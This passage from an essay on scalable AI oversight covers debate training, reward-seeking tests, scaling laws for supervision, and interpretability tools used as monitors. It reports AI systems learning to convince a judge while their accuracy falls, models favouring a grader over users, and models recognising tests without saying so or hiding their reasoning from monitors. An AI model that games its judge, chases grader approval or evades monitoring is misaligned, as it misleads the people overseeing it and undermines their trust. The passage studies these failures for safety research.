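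The solver's accuracy in mathematics rose at first and then fell, but its reward kept rising because it was getting better at convincing the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and its verdicts became less and less reliable.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to act as a critic as well. The critic argued that the solution was wrong, and earned whatever share of the votes the solver lost. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.74%, against 72.63% without a critic and 77.30% for a solver trained on the answer key. On this basis the researchers report that debate recovered

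(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the gap. This differs from Burns and colleagues' measure, which starts from the supervisor's own score. The judge could solve 66.70% of the problems itself. Starting from there, training without a critic recovers 56% of the gap and debate recovers 76%.

The peak scores also make training without a critic look better than it would be in practice, because a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and might go on training long after it had started to fall. For a supervisor, accuracy that lasts is probably more useful than the extra two points.

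Debate needed careful adjustment to work. In early runs the critic soon won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. The limit restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and keeping its replies short. Adding a rebuttal from the solver then brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge. Extra rounds may therefore help a weak judge in training, even though Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from them in single verdicts.

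In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic learned only slowly, even though a separate test showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its verdicts too erratic.

Kenton and colleagues describe an earlier finding, first released in 2024 by Jiaxin Wen and others, that training on human ratings can also lead a language model to give convincing but factually flawed answers.

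A model could drift this way without pursuing approval as a goal, because training keeps whatever earns a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested whether models do have that goal. Suppose a model learns that its grader likes a certain programming style and starts to use it. It may be seeking the reward, or it may assume that users like the style too. To separate the two, the researchers trained models further on invented documents, which taught them that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, and then checked whose preference each model followed.

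They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run without safety training, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. A single run of that kind doesn't show how common the tendency is in released models, and a belief instilled through invented documents may not work like one acquired in ordinary training. But the result is worrying for supervisors with weaker judgement. When a grader judges well, a system whose goal is to please it will mostly do the same things as one whose goal is to serve users. The two behave differently in cases where the grader makes mistakes, and the grader is least likely to notice those cases.

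### How the odds change as the gap widens

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly supervision becomes less reliable as the system becomes more capable than its supervisor. They treated supervision as a game between the two and gave each player an Elo rating specific to that game. In their model, the rating stays flat while a player's general ability is too low to understand the task, then rises linearly with ability, and flattens again when further ability no longer helps.

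They also studied chains of supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. For a total gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, they predicted these chances of success:

| Task | Chance of successful supervision |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of finding hidden opponents) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
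| Wargames | 9.4% |

Under the Elo formula, a player 400 points behind can expect to score about 9%, so on three of the four tasks the supervisor does little better than in an open contest. The supervisor does much better in Debate but still fails almost half the time. The supervisor's chances of success fall further when the systems are stronger.

Whether a chain helps depends on how much the task favours the supervisor. If the task gives the supervisor a 300-point head start, a single step of 400 points leaves it effectively 100 points behind, and it succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps of 200, each supervisor is 100 points ahead and succeeds 64% of the time, so both succeed 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 41% of the time. With three steps, each succeeds 72% of the time, but all three succeed only 38% of the time. Without the head start, a single step would succeed 9% of the time and a chain of two only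 6%. Chains help most when the supervisor's job is easier than the system's, as checking often is.

These figures are predictions from contests between language models. The debate figure isn't comparable with Carro and colleagues' results, because it is for a stronger system debating a weaker one, whereas their trial had two equal debaters arguing before a weaker judge. A real system might also not try to defeat its supervisor, in which case the figures would be too pessimistic.

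### What kind of gap the experiments create

Khan's judges were at a disadvantage because they could not read the passage. They lacked information, as in the forecasting example with the private poll, and a few minutes of reading would have supplied it. The people in Carro and colleagues' trial lacked facts about supersonic aircraft that they could have looked up. Such trials fairly test supervisors who are short of time, but we can learn little from them about supervisors who have every fact and still can't see what matters.

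Pairing a weaker model with a stronger one comes closer to people overseeing a superhuman system. Gemini 3 Flash saw the same puzzles as Gemini 3.1 Pro and solved a fifth as many, but the two models probably have much in common. Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and solver had similar designs and training data, and that human supervisors of a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways from a model judge. They add that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case their experiment closely resembles real practice.

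The gap in that experiment was also small. The solver started slightly below the judge's 66.7% and reached at most 74.7%, with a critic.

The answer keys are a deeper limitation. To score a judge, researchers need questions with known answers, so they mostly choose questions that people can already settle. Such questions exclude any correct judgement that every available expert would reject. Chess might come closer to including such judgements. Club players could choose between two moves after hearing a debate, and a long computer search could supply the key. Extra time would not remove the gap between player and computer, because a club player could spend a whole weekend on one position and still misjudge AlphaZero's roundabout bishop move. The key might still be wrong, as Stockfish was about Leela's fortress.

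The experiments may also make supervisors look worse than they would be in practice. Carro and colleagues' judges read a few hundred words each and had no reason to become experts. A company making a serious decision could hire specialists, give them weeks and let them run tests.

### Supervision without an answer key

A company assessing its own most capable model has no answer key for the question it cares about most, whether the model's aims are what they seem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (aims or behaviour their developers did not intend) that has gone unnoticed. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report includes a review by Claude, the system under assessment.

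METR's staff reviewed this argument in October. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

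The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, but it redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. Their reason for reassurance will weaken as models improve. If the methods might miss a higher risk, a clean result is only limited evidence that the risk is low.

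Supervisors mostly rely on what a model does and on the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Anthropic worries that this will stop being enough, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that researchers poorly understand the limits of many of them.

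One response is to read the model's internal activity directly. As a language model runs, each layer produces long lists of numbers, like the ones Schut and colleagues searched for chess concepts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns such a list into ordinary text. It uses two copies of the model. The first writes a description of the numbers, and the second is trained to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry much of the information in the list.

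Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool's descriptions revealed cases where the model took a situation for a test without mentioning it, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. In a separate exercise, AI agents with the tool did better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

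The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read, so a fluent description may still mislead. Lindsey reports that some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models in everyday use are now built on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Such a tool could also help with a gap in judgement. If the lending system in the earlier example approved loans while its internal activity kept referring to one supplier, the tool's description might mention that supplier, and the auditors would know what to investigate. The tool would help less with a judgement too complex to describe briefly.
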